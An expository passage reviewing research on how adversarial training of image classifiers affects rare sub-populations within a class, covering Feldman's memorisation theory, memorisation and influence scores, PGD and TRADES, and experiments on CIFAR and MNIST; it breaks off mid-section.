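# How adversarial training treats rare sub-populations within a class, and whether the loss can be reversed

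## What is a rare sub-population, and what does adversarial training change?

Adversarial training is a method of making classifiers resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images. During adversarial training, a network learns from images altered, within a fixed limit, to be as hard as possible for it to classify, whereas standard training uses the images unaltered. The resulting networks withstand attacks that defeat ordinary ones, but they make more mistakes on unaltered images. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proposed that some of these extra mistakes occur because adversarially trained networks fail to learn unusual members of a class, such as a rare kind of cat.

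### Rare kinds inside a class

Pictures labelled "bird" show many species, in different settings and at different distances. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats such a class as a mixture of sub-populations, each with its own frequency. A training set of 5,000 birds might contain 3,000 songbirds on branches, 1,500 ducks and gulls, and 500 pictures of kinds that appear only a handful of times or once, such as a cassowary, a penguin from behind, or a hummingbird blurred in flight. A rare sub-population is one of these small groups, whose members resemble one another but not the bulk of the class. The groups need not match categories a person would name, because they depend on the features the network uses, which Feldman notes are often fairly low-level.

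Class imbalance is a different problem, in which a whole labelled class has few examples, say 50 lizards against 5,000 birds. Counting the labels reveals that imbalance, but it doesn't reveal that cassowaries are rare, because they carry the same label as songbirds. A dataset with exactly equal classes can therefore still contain many rare groups. Unlabelled subclasses in medical data pose the same difficulty.

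Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, argue that research on memorisation has mostly looked at class imbalance, and that work on unusual examples tends to group them with errors. For instance, a lobster that is hard to see against a cluttered background is a valid but atypical example, and a network needs better features to handle it. A crab labelled "lobster" is noise, and the label should be corrected. During training, however, the two can look much the same.

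### Feldman's long-tail argument

Networks commonly reach 95 to 100% accuracy on their training images but often only 50 to 80% on test images. To score that high in training, they have to fit even unusual images, including mislabelled ones. Feldman argues that fitting these images is beneficial, whereas the traditional view treats it as a fault to suppress by keeping the model simple.

Suppose a training set holds *n* images and exactly one of them is a cassowary. Cassowaries may make up roughly 1/*n* of all images, in which case more will probably appear in later data. The image may instead be an outlier, unlike anything that will appear again, or its label may be wrong. A learner can't tell which is true from a single example. Fitting the example improves accuracy on later cassowaries in the first case and adds almost no error in the second, so the policy with the lowest expected error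 is to fit every such single example, even though this also fits outliers and some mislabelled images.

Feldman turns this into a bound. In the simplest version of the model each sub-population is a single point, whose frequency $\alpha$ comes from a given spread of frequencies. For any learning algorithm $A$,

$$\mathrm{err}(A)\;\ge\;\mathrm{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ gets wrong}],\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

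Here opt is the lowest error that any algorithm could reach, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a point given that it appeared exactly once in *n* draws. The proof splits the test error into two parts, one for points that occurred in training and one for points that did not. Each point that appeared exactly once and that the model gets wrong adds its frequency, on average $\tau_1$, to the first part. Better guesses about unseen points reduce only the second part, so they cannot bring the total below the bound.

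How much this matters depends on how the sub-population frequencies are distributed. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 sub-populations and 50,000 training examples, where the frequencies follow Zipf's law (the *i*-th most common sub-population has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*). Each example the algorithm fails to fit then adds at least about 0.47/*n* to the error. About 17% of the examples are singletons. In a ten-class problem where the best possible error is about 15%, an algorithm that fails to fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher. If hardly any sub-populations have a frequency near 1/*n*, the added error is close to zero.

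The argument assumes that a group's label is hard to infer from the other groups and that labels are mostly right. When labels are noisy, not fitting a singleton adds less error, and the amount is proportional to the margin by which the observed label is likelier to be correct than any other. A mislabelled songbird among thousands of correctly labelled ones is not a singleton. The rest of the data is enough to infer the right label, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

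A later theoretical paper, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), extends the benefit of memorising to test examples that combine features seen separately in training. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) describe how memorising can backfire. If a network classifies most examples by a spurious feature (a cue that usually accompanies the label but does not determine it) and memorises the exceptions, its training loss reaches zero, which leaves no training signal to learn a better cue. A network can therefore fit a rare example without learning anything useful about the example's group.

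### Measuring memorisation and influence

To test any of this on real images, researchers need to find the rare examples without labels for them. Feldman's solution is a score for each training example. Let $S$ be the training set, $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without example *i*, and $h$ the network that comes out of training. Then

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

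where the probabilities run over the randomness of training, such as the random starting weights. Say that networks classify the cassowary correctly 90% of the time when it is in the training set and 20% of the time when it is not. Its memorisation score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A plain songbird might get 0.99 and 0.98, for a score of 0.01, because the other songbirds already supply its label. The review *SoK* (2023) calls the same quantity self-influence.

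The influence score asks the same question about a different image. For training example *i* and test example *j*,

$$\mathrm{infl}(A,S,i,j)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x'_j)=y'_j].$$

If the test set contains a second cassowary, and networks classify it correctly 60% of the time when trained with the first and 30% of the time when trained without it, the first cassowary's influence on the second is 0.3.

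Computing these scores directly would require retraining many times without each image, which means millions of runs for a set of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated them with far fewer runs. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, with each network seeing a random 70% of the training images. Any one image was therefore in the training set of about 2,800 networks and missing from that of about 1,200, and the difference in accuracy between the two groups estimates its score. Feldman and Zhang could use the same 4,000 networks for every image. They applied the same method to MNIST (handwritten digits) and, with 2,000 networks, to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

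High scores were common, with about 32% of ImageNet training images scoring 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number of images at random. The difference is real but not large, given that about a third of the data was removed.

In their second experiment, they looked for pairs of CIFAR-100 images in which a training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image of the same class. They found 1,015 pairs, involving 888 test images, or 8.88% of the test set. Of those test images, 774 depended on just one training image. They then removed the training images in these pairs and trained again. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 linked test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points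 lost overall. So removing at most about 2% of the training images greatly reduced accuracy on a small set of similar test images and had very little effect elsewhere, as Feldman's argument predicts. On MNIST, where the images vary much less, they found only 35 pairs.

Some of this effect comes from how people assembled the datasets. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates, which are common in CIFAR-100, or from photographs taken in one session. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, in pairs that looked alike but mostly did not come from one set of photographs. So duplicates cannot explain the whole effect, though they probably account for more than their share of the lost accuracy. There is less evidence for data other than images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on text, and Li and colleagues think its results support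 it.

Later work on adversarial training uses these scores, usually calling high-scoring examples "atypical" and low-scoring ones "typical". In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) chose a cut-off of 0.15, which makes about 40% of CIFAR-100's training images atypical. Class imbalance doesn't explain that figure, since every class has 500 training images. But 40% is far more than most people would mean by "rare", and the high-scoring images that Feldman and Zhang inspected were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled pictures, so an atypical example is only a rough stand-in for a member of a rare sub-population.

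Feldman's score also captures only one kind of memorisation. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recomputed it on CIFAR-100 with a different network and found no correlation with a second measure of memorisation, based on the prediction of random labels. Both measures may be sound, because Feldman's score measures whether an image's correct classification depends on its own presence in training, and a network may store a good deal about an image that it could have classified correctly without training on it. Feldman and Zhang also computed their scores with standard training, so when Sanyal and colleagues reused them, they were asking what adversarial training does to images that a standard network has to memorise. An adversarially trained network may have to memorise different images.

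### From standard to adversarial training

Standard training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's prediction moves away from the correct label:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

Adversarial training inserts a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

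For each image, $\delta$ is the alteration that increases the loss most among those no larger than $\epsilon$, the perturbation radius. The size of an alteration is usually measured as the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Xu and colleagues use 8/255, so no colour value changes by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Other experiments limit the combined change across all pixels (the $\ell_2$ norm), and the same radius is not comparable between the two norms. To fit the cassowary, the model must correctly classify every altered version within the radius, not only the original image as in standard training.

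TRADES, a variant that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's predicted probabilities shift when the image changes. Only the first term uses the label. The second term is lower when the predictions shift less, whether or not they are correct, and $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

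Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that works as follows.

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within $\epsilon$ of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small fixed step in that direction.
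4. If the result lies outside the permitted radius, bring it back to the nearest permitted point. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

During training, the attack alters each batch of images, and one training step then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered batch. Adversarial training takes many times more computation than standard training because the attack itself runs for many steps. In one of their MNIST experiments, for example, Sanyal and colleagues used 30 attack steps with a radius of 0.3.

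### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and two claims

A network trained this way has two accuracies. Clean accuracy is the probability that it classifies an unaltered test image correctly. Robust accuracy is the probability that it gives the right answer at every point within $\epsilon$ of the image. The unaltered image is one of those points, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Researchers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack such as PGD and counting the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper estimate, because a stronger attack might have caused more errors. Xu and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-100 and measured 57% clean and 22% robust accuracy on test images. On the training images, the figures were over 99% and 85%.

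Two claims about rare groups, one about clean accuracy and one about robust accuracy, need separate evidence. Sanyal and colleagues claim that rare groups lose clean accuracy when adversarial training replaces standard training. Typical images lose some too, so this matters only if rare groups lose more. Xu and colleagues claim that rare groups gain little robust accuracy in return. Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose a standard network classifies 75% of test cassowaries correctly, but almost none under attack. If an adversarially trained network scored 50% clean and 45% robust, the first claim would be right and the second wrong. If it scored 75% clean and 8% robust, the second would be right and the first wrong. A remedy that raised clean accuracy from 50% to 75% might therefore leave those cassowaries as easy to attack as before.

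## What happens to rare examples during adversarial training and at test time?

An adversarially trained network can fail on a rare kind of image in two ways. It may never fit the training examples, and so learn nothing that applies to similar images, or it may fit them and still misclassify similar test images. Sanyal and colleagues found unfitted training images on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-100, Xu and colleagues' networks fitted nearly all the unusual training images but still did badly on the matching test images.

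### Unfitted images on CIFAR-10

Sanyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks limited in the $\ell_2$ norm. The accuracies below are for unaltered images and are the same in the 2020 preprint and the 2021 ICLR conference paper.

| Perturbation radius ($\ell_2$) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 99.98% | 95.25% | 4.73 points |
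| 0.25 | 97.23% | 92.77% | 4.46 points |
| 1.0 | 86.03% | 81.62% | 4.41 points |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the standard network missed about 10 of them, while the adversarially trained networks missed about 1,400 at radius 0.25 and about 7,000 at radius 1.0. Training and test accuracy fall at nearly the same rate. We would expect this if failing to fit some training images made the network miss a similar share of test images, but also if adversarial training simply made the network somewhat worse at everything. To distinguish these explanations, we need to know which images the network missed.

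Sanyal and colleagues examined the training images that a standard network classified correctly and an adversarially trained one did not. Using memorisation scores computed by Feldman and Zhang, they found that these images had higher scores than their class as a whole, in every class. The 2021 version adds a similar comparison for test images, in which the ones that the adversarially trained network misclassified depended more on some single training image than test images usually do. The paper plots both comparisons as distributions and gives no summary statistic.

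The missed images are disproportionately atypical, but adversarial training doesn't necessarily miss most atypical images. Xu and colleagues report that over 10% of CIFAR-10's training images, or at least 5,000, have a memorisation score above 0.15. At radius 0.25 the network missed only about 1,400 images in total, so even if all of those were atypical, it must have fitted more than 70% of the atypical images. At radius 1.0, the 7,000 missed images could include most or all of the atypical ones.

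Sanyal and colleagues also show pairs of similar-looking images, one from the training set and one from the test set. The standard network classifies both correctly, and the adversarially trained network misclassifies both. For each misclassified test image, they looked at the ten most influential training images among those the network had also misclassified, and chose a similar one by eye. The CIFAR-10 pairs come from a network trained at radius 0.25, and the MNIST pairs from a TRADES network trained at radius 0.3. The 2021 version adds ImageNet pairs, which they found using a website that displays Feldman and Zhang's high-influence pairs.

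These pairs show that the failure happens, but not how often, because Sanyal and colleagues searched only among images that the network had already got wrong. They also call the training image "responsible" for the error on the test image, which goes further than the evidence. The influence scores come from standard networks, and the researchers didn't repeat the adversarial training in a way that made the network fit the training image. Even if the network had fit that image, it might still have misclassified the test image.

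### Wrong labels on MNIST

On Feldman's account, a learner can't tell a single rare example from a mislabelled one. If adversarial training leaves rare examples unfitted for this reason, it should leave mislabelled ones unfitted too, and those are easy to produce. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training set. A standard network fitted the whole set, random labels included. An adversarially trained network, after the same training regime, misclassified 997 training images. Of these, 994 came from the set with randomised labels, according to the preprint. (The published version calls the 994 "mislabelled".)

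This evidence is weaker than it looks, because 994 is a small share of the wrong labels. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 15% is 9,000. If the random labels were spread evenly over the ten digits, about 900 of them were correct by chance, which leaves about 8,100 wrong ones. The network did not fit 994 of those, or about 12%, but fitted the other 7,100 or so. Both versions of the paper say that robust training "ignores" label noise, which is too strong. The preprint's section title, that robust training avoids memorising "(some) label noise", is closer to the result.

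The network was selective, since almost every image it missed had a random label. But it missed only three of the roughly 51,000 images whose labels nobody had changed, so it evidently fitted nearly all of MNIST's very oddly written digits. Those three may well have been mislabelled to begin with, since MNIST contains mistakes of its own.

 MNIST also has few rare groups, so it is a weak test of what happens to them.

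Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels that were already present in MNIST and CIFAR-10. They show a selection and report that standard training fitted every one, while neither plain adversarial training nor TRADES fitted any. In the preprint, they mention inspecting all the training errors of the robust models by hand. If that is how they found the wrong labels, the result is weak evidence, because a search through a model's errors can't find a mislabelled image that the model fitted.

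Their other experiments suggest why it might help a network to leave such examples unfitted. They took one "0" and one "1" from MNIST, made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to one or the other, and flipped some of the labels. They then trained a small network in the standard way and attacked it. At a noise variance of 0.1, the images of each digit were so alike that the network couldn't fit the flipped labels, and its errors stayed low with or without an attack. At 0.5, it fitted every flipped label, and its test error rose, though its error under attack rose further. At 0.3, the test error stayed very low, but the error under attack climbed quickly once the network began to fit the flipped labels.

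The pattern was the same on the full MNIST set and CIFAR-10, with three types of network. As the number of random labels increased, attacks succeeded more easily, while clean test error grew much more slowly. Sanyal and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, fitting wrong labels must have this effect. They hypothesise that leaving rare examples unfitted similarly improves robustness but lowers accuracy on similar test images. But these experiments varied only the number of wrong labels, and fitting a rare example with the right label, such as a cassowary, need not make its neighbours easier to attack.

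### Fitted in training, misclassified at test time

Xu and colleagues tracked atypical images during 200 epochs (passes through the training set) of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100. They trained a ResNet18 and a much wider network, WRN28-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. They counted a test image as atypical if at least one atypical training image had an influence above 0.15 on it.

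By the end of training, both networks classified nearly 100% of the unaltered atypical training images correctly. Under attack, the ResNet18 still classified about 80% of them correctly, and the wider network nearly all. Adversarial training therefore did fit the rare examples, at least on this dataset and at this radius.

Clean accuracy on atypical test images rose slowly during training and ended near 40%. Robust accuracy on them was about 10% in both the early and the last epochs, regardless of how well the network fitted the training images. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. This is good evidence that atypical images gain little robustness from adversarial training.

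Whether rare images also lose more clean accuracy than typical ones depends on how accurate a standard network is on the same test images. Xu and colleagues plot this accuracy in an appendix and describe it as good, but they don't give a number in the text. The closest published number comes from Feldman and Zhang, whose standard networks scored about 72% on 888 CIFAR-100 test images. They selected those images in almost the same way, but with a stricter cut-off for the training images and a different network.

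If 72% is roughly the right baseline, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on atypical test images by about 32 percentage points, to 40%. Accuracy on typical test images was 88.3% at that point, so it had fallen by at most 12 points, even if the standard network had classified them all correctly. On this rough comparison, which mixes two studies, atypical images lose considerably more accuracy.

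On the same 888 test images, Feldman and Zhang's standard networks still scored 45% after being retrained without the linked training images. Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained networks scored 40%, even though they had the corresponding training images and fitted them. Part of this shortfall is general, because adversarially trained networks are less accurate on most images. Still, fitting a rare training image seems to help an adversarially trained network much less than one would guess from its training accuracy.

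### The effect of early stopping

Robust accuracy on held-out images usually peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, which researchers call robust overfitting, so practitioners commonly keep the model from the peak rather than the last epoch. Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with plain adversarial training for 160 epochs and report results for two checkpoints (saved copies of the network). The most robust checkpoint came at around epoch 80, and the one with the best clean accuracy came near the end.

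| CIFAR-100 test images | Most robust checkpoint | Most accurate checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, clean | 56.9% | 57.8% | +0.9 |
| All, robust | 27.4% | 21.9% | −5.5 |
| Typical, clean | 90.6% | 88.3% | −2.3 |
| Typical, robust | 59.0% | 51.0% | −8.0 |
| Atypical, clean | 29.5% | 40.1% | +10.6 |
| Atypical, robust | 7.7% | 8.3% | +0.6 |

Early stopping raises average robust accuracy by 5.5 points and lowers average clean accuracy by less than one point, but it lowers clean accuracy on atypical images by 10.6 points, or about a quarter. Average clean accuracy changes little because clean accuracy on typical images rises slightly.

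Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows much the same pattern. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 at the same radius. Robust accuracy fell from 52.6% at its peak to 44.9% at the end of training, while clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 84.8%. They didn't break down the one-point gain by type of image, so it is unclear whether it also came from atypical images.

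When training stops matters because networks learn common patterns first. In the experiment with one "0" and one "1", Sanyal and colleagues' network classified the correctly labelled images well by iteration 20 and had fitted the flipped labels by iteration 160. Dong and colleagues saw the same order in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with partly random labels, where test accuracy peaked before the network fitted the random labels. In Xu and colleagues' 200-epoch runs, accuracy on typical test images began to drop after about epoch 100, when the networks also began to fit more of the atypical training images. Stopping early therefore leaves out the images the network would have fitted late, including both mislabelled images and correctly labelled but atypical ones.

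The size of the effect varies considerably. On 50 classes of Tiny ImageNet, at a radius of 4/255, clean accuracy on atypical images was only 3.2 points lower at the most robust checkpoint (41.5%) than at the most accurate one (44.7%). For the wider network on CIFAR-100, Xu and colleagues list identical overall figures for the two checkpoints, so the checkpoints may not have differed. They don't report how much any of these results vary across repeated runs. Dong and colleagues found that robust overfitting does not occur when the radius is small, so there is less reason to stop training early in that case.

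Training longer does not improve robustness on atypical images, which stays near 8% at both checkpoints. Even this figure is probably an overestimate. When Xu and colleagues replaced PGD with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, overall robust accuracy fell from 27.4% to 23.6% at one checkpoint and from 21.9% to 20.2% at the other.

TRADES did somewhat better on atypical images in the same comparison, with 37.3% clean and 10.9% robust accuracy. Its overall figures (56.6% and 26.9%) were very close to those of the most robust plain checkpoint, so a network can apparently have nearly the same overall robustness while losing less accuracy on atypical images.

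### Can adversarial training memorise at all?

With completely random labels, every training image is like a singleton, because no other image helps to predict its label. A network can fit these labels only by memorising them. Dong and colleagues used this to test whether adversarially trained networks can memorise. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, once with the true labels and once with random ones.

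Plain adversarial training and TRADES both reached almost 100% training accuracy on the true labels, with and without an attack. On random labels, TRADES again reached nearly 100% on both measures, but plain adversarial training failed to converge. The same difference appeared on CIFAR-100, on a set of photographed house numbers (where TRADES did not quite reach 100%), with two other kinds of network, and with an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0. TRADES could still fit random labels at a radius of 16/255. At 32/255, neither method could, and even the true labels were too hard to fit under attack.

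A network of this size can therefore store every CIFAR-10 image under an arbitrary label, together with its altered versions. It should have room for a few thousand rare images with correct labels, so lack of capacity is a poor explanation for why it doesn't store them at the usual radius.

Dong and colleagues trace the failure of the plain method to its loss. TRADES includes a loss on unaltered images, and in the first 25 epochs the network began to fit those while its accuracy under attack had not yet started to rise. The plain method trains only on altered images, and the alterations change whenever the weights do. Let $L$ be the loss on an unaltered image and $J$ the loss on its worst altered version. For two sets of weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, they prove that

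$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta J(\theta_2)\|_2\;\le\;\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L(\theta_2)\|_2+2\epsilon K,$$

where $K$ limits how fast the gradient of $L$ can change as the image changes. If the two sets of weights are almost the same, the first term on the right is close to zero, but $2\epsilon K$ is not. The gradient that guides training can therefore jump after a tiny step, and the possible jump grows with the radius.

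An upper bound only allows for such jumps, so Dong and colleagues also measured the gradients. When they moved the weights of an untrained network slightly, the plain method's gradient changed abruptly and the gradients of TRADES changed more smoothly. They then trained a network on a mixture of the two losses,

$$(1-\gamma)\,L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\gamma\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big),$$

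and raised $\gamma$ gradually from 0 to 1. This converged on random labels, even though the loss at the end is exactly that of plain adversarial training. The plain method's difficulty seems to lie in getting to a solution that fits random labels, since such a solution exists and training can reach it by another route.

It is less clear how much this matters for rare examples, because a dataset with entirely random labels is very different from one with a few atypical bird images among thousands of typical ones. The plain method also failed when 80% of the labels were random, but it fitted CIFAR-10 with its true labels almost perfectly, including the atypical images. Unstable gradients probably don't prevent the model from fitting rare examples, but they might delay it, which would matter if training stops early.

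### Why the results differ

The experiments on true labels differ in almost every setting that could matter.

| | Sanyal and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
| Norm and radius | $\ell_2$, 0.25 and 1.0 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 |
| Network | ResNet-50 | ResNet18 and WRN28-10 | WRN-28-10 |
| Clean training accuracy | 97.23% and 86.03% | over 99% and 100% | almost 100% |

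The attack radii don't support the explanation that Sanyal and colleagues left more images unfitted because they used stronger attacks. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a total $\ell_2$ change of about 1.74, well above the $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0. An $\ell_2$ attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels, so neither attack is strictly stronger. But the $\ell_\infty$ attack is not obviously milder, and the networks trained against it fitted almost every image.

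The dataset is also an unlikely explanation, because Dong and colleagues used CIFAR-10 too, and CIFAR-100 has a larger share of atypical images. That leaves the network and the details of training. Sanyal and colleagues describe their CIFAR training procedures only as standard, without saying how many epochs they trained the ResNet-50s for or which checkpoint they kept. Dong and colleagues switched off data augmentation (random changes such as crops and flips) and other regularisation in their main comparison, which makes a training set easier to fit. Sanyal and colleagues' networks had plausibly not reached the late phase of training, when networks fit atypical images. Training the same ResNet-50 for longer at radius 1.0, and recording which images it fits and when, would test this.

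Averaged over a whole training set, the memorisation score is roughly the gap between training and test accuracy, because networks do about as well on images left out of training as on test images. In Sanyal and colleagues' results, that gap is 4.7 points for standard training and 4.4 points for adversarial training at radius 1.0. If adversarial training had only stopped networks from memorising the atypical images, the gap should have shrunk towards zero. It hardly changed, so other images must have come to depend more on being in the training set.

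On CIFAR-100 the gap between training and test accuracy is larger, at about 42 points for Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet18. The gap is about 24 points for a standard network that fits nearly all its training images and scores 76% on test images, as Feldman and Zhang's did. This agrees with earlier work, cited in Li and colleagues' survey, which reports that adversarially trained models memorise more training examples than standard ones. Some adversarially trained networks fail to fit certain images that a standard network would memorise, but others memorise those images and gain little from it at test time, so it is misleading to say that adversarial training avoids memorisation.

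### How well do the scores identify rare groups?

Most of this evidence relies on memorisation scores from standard networks, but the images that are hard for those networks may not be the same ones that are hard for adversarially trained networks. Dong and colleagues trained two networks from different random starts and ranked all the training images by their loss under attack. The two rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean identical order). This suggests that some images are consistently hard for adversarial training, but Dong and colleagues didn't check whether these images have high memorisation scores. Computing the scores for adversarially trained networks would settle this, but it would require thousands of adversarial training runs.

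The choice of test images also favours standard training. A test image counts as atypical only if training on some particular image makes standard networks noticeably more likely to classify it correctly. This excludes rare images that standard networks always get wrong, even if an adversarially trained network gets them right. The drop in accuracy from standard to adversarial training therefore looks larger than it would on an independently chosen set of rare images.

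Xu and colleagues excluded typical test images that standard networks classify correctly less than 80% of the time, but they did not filter the atypical images this way. Some of the gap between 88% on typical images and 40% on atypical ones is therefore due to the filter. The comparison between the two checkpoints is more reliable because it uses the same atypical images both times.

The scores can also miss a rare group with several members, because they measure the effect of removing one image at a time. Suppose a training set contains ten very similar cassowaries. If one is removed, the model can still learn the label from the other nine, so each has a low memorisation score, and the prediction for a cassowary in the test set may not depend on any single one. All of these images could count as typical, although cassowaries make up only 0.2% of a class of 5,000 birds. The scores are best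 at finding images that are the only one of their kind, but Sanyal and colleagues' example of a rare sub-population, a special kind of cat, could easily have a dozen members.

Conversely, a high score may only mean that an image is ambiguous or mislabelled. Xu and colleagues assume that CIFAR-100 has few or no wrong labels. If that is wrong, some of the "atypical" images that their networks failed to learn from were mislabelled.

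Labelled subclasses would avoid most of these difficulties. CIFAR-100 has both coarse and fine labels, so one could remove most examples of one fine class, train networks on the coarse labels, and compare clean accuracy on that class after standard and adversarial training. None of the three papers reports such a comparison, although Sanyal and colleagues use the fine labels for another experiment. In their March 2025 survey, Li and colleagues still relied mainly on these three papers to describe how adversarial training treats atypical examples.

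## Why would robust training misclassify a rare group?

Researchers have suggested that robust training may misclassify a rare group because protecting it would leave a larger group open to attack, because its examples look like labelling mistakes, because there are too few of them to learn robustness from, or because the network learns a poor boundary. Some of these explanations would make the loss of accuracy unavoidable at a given perturbation radius, while others mean that better training might prevent it. Groups can compete even when the input has only one feature.

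### A threshold example

Suppose each input is one number. The negative class (50% of the data) is at 0, the main positive group (47%) at 3, and a rare positive group (3%) at 1. The model predicts "positive" for any input above a threshold $t$. Standard training can reach perfect accuracy with any $t$ between 0 and 1.

If an attacker can move each input by up to 0.6, negatives can reach 0.6, so the model protects them only if $t$ is at least 0.6. Rare positives can move down to 0.4, so protecting them requires a $t$ below 0.4, and no threshold protects both groups.

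| Threshold | Groups that the attack defeats | Robust error | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | Negatives | 50% | 0% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Negatives, rare positives | 53% | 0% |
| 0.6 to 1 | Rare positives | 3% | 0% |
| 1 to 2.4 | Rare positives | 3% | 3% |
| 2.4 to 3 | All positives | 50% | 3% |

The lowest robust error is 3%, and any threshold from 0.6 to 2.4 achieves it. The midpoint, 1.5, keeps both large groups as far as possible from the boundary, but it misclassifies the whole rare group even without an attack. A threshold of 0.8 has the same robust error and classifies every unaltered input correctly. At this radius, the model has to give up robustness on the rare group but not clean accuracy.

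The training loss determines which of these thresholds the model learns. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, keeps falling as inputs move further onto the correct side of the boundary, so training moves the boundary away from the large groups. Suppose the model's probability of "positive" is $1/(1+e^{-k(x-t)})$, and training fits both $k$ and $t$. The adversarial loss at radius 0.6 is then lowest at about $t=1.23$, which misclassifies the rare group. If half of the loss comes from unaltered inputs instead, the minimum moves to about $t=0.96$, which is just low enough to classify the rare group correctly, and the robust error is still 3%. TRADES also includes a loss on unaltered inputs, which may be why it kept more accuracy on atypical CIFAR-100 images than the most robust plain model.

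The conflict disappears when the radius is small enough. At a radius of 0.4, any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 protects all three groups, and that range widens as the radius shrinks.

Giving the rare group more weight is less effective. If each rare example counts $w$ times, a threshold between 0.6 and 2.4 has a weighted robust error of $3w$, while a threshold below 0.4 has an error of 50. The lower threshold becomes the better choice only when $w$ exceeds 50/3, or about 16.7. The model then protects the rare group, but the attack succeeds on every negative. Restoring only clean accuracy takes less weight. With the cross-entropy loss above, a weight of about 5 moves the threshold just below 1, and the negatives stay protected.

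Training could also use a smaller radius for the rare group alone. If the radius is 0.3 for the rare group and 0.6 for the others, any threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 meets every requirement. A suitable threshold exists whenever the rare group's radius is below 0.4, and the model then classifies all unaltered rare examples correctly. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.6 can still make the model misclassify those examples.

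More generally, the unavoidable loss depends on the distance $D$ between a rare example and the nearest example of another class:

- If $D>2\epsilon$, a classifier can protect both.
- If $\epsilon<D\le 2\epsilon$, some altered input could have come from either example, like 0.5 in the case above. No classifier of any shape can protect both examples, but it can still classify both correctly when they are unaltered.
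- If $D\le\epsilon$, the rare example is itself a permitted alteration of its neighbour. Protecting the neighbour then means misclassifying the rare example even without an attack.

### Competing margins in trained networks

Sanyal and colleagues looked for this kind of competition in a two-dimensional problem. They scattered non-overlapping circles of different sizes over a plane and gave each circle one of two labels. They sampled the data evenly across the circles' total area, so the small circles received fewer points and acted as rare sub-populations. They trained two networks, one with two layers of 1,000 neurons and one with four layers of 100.

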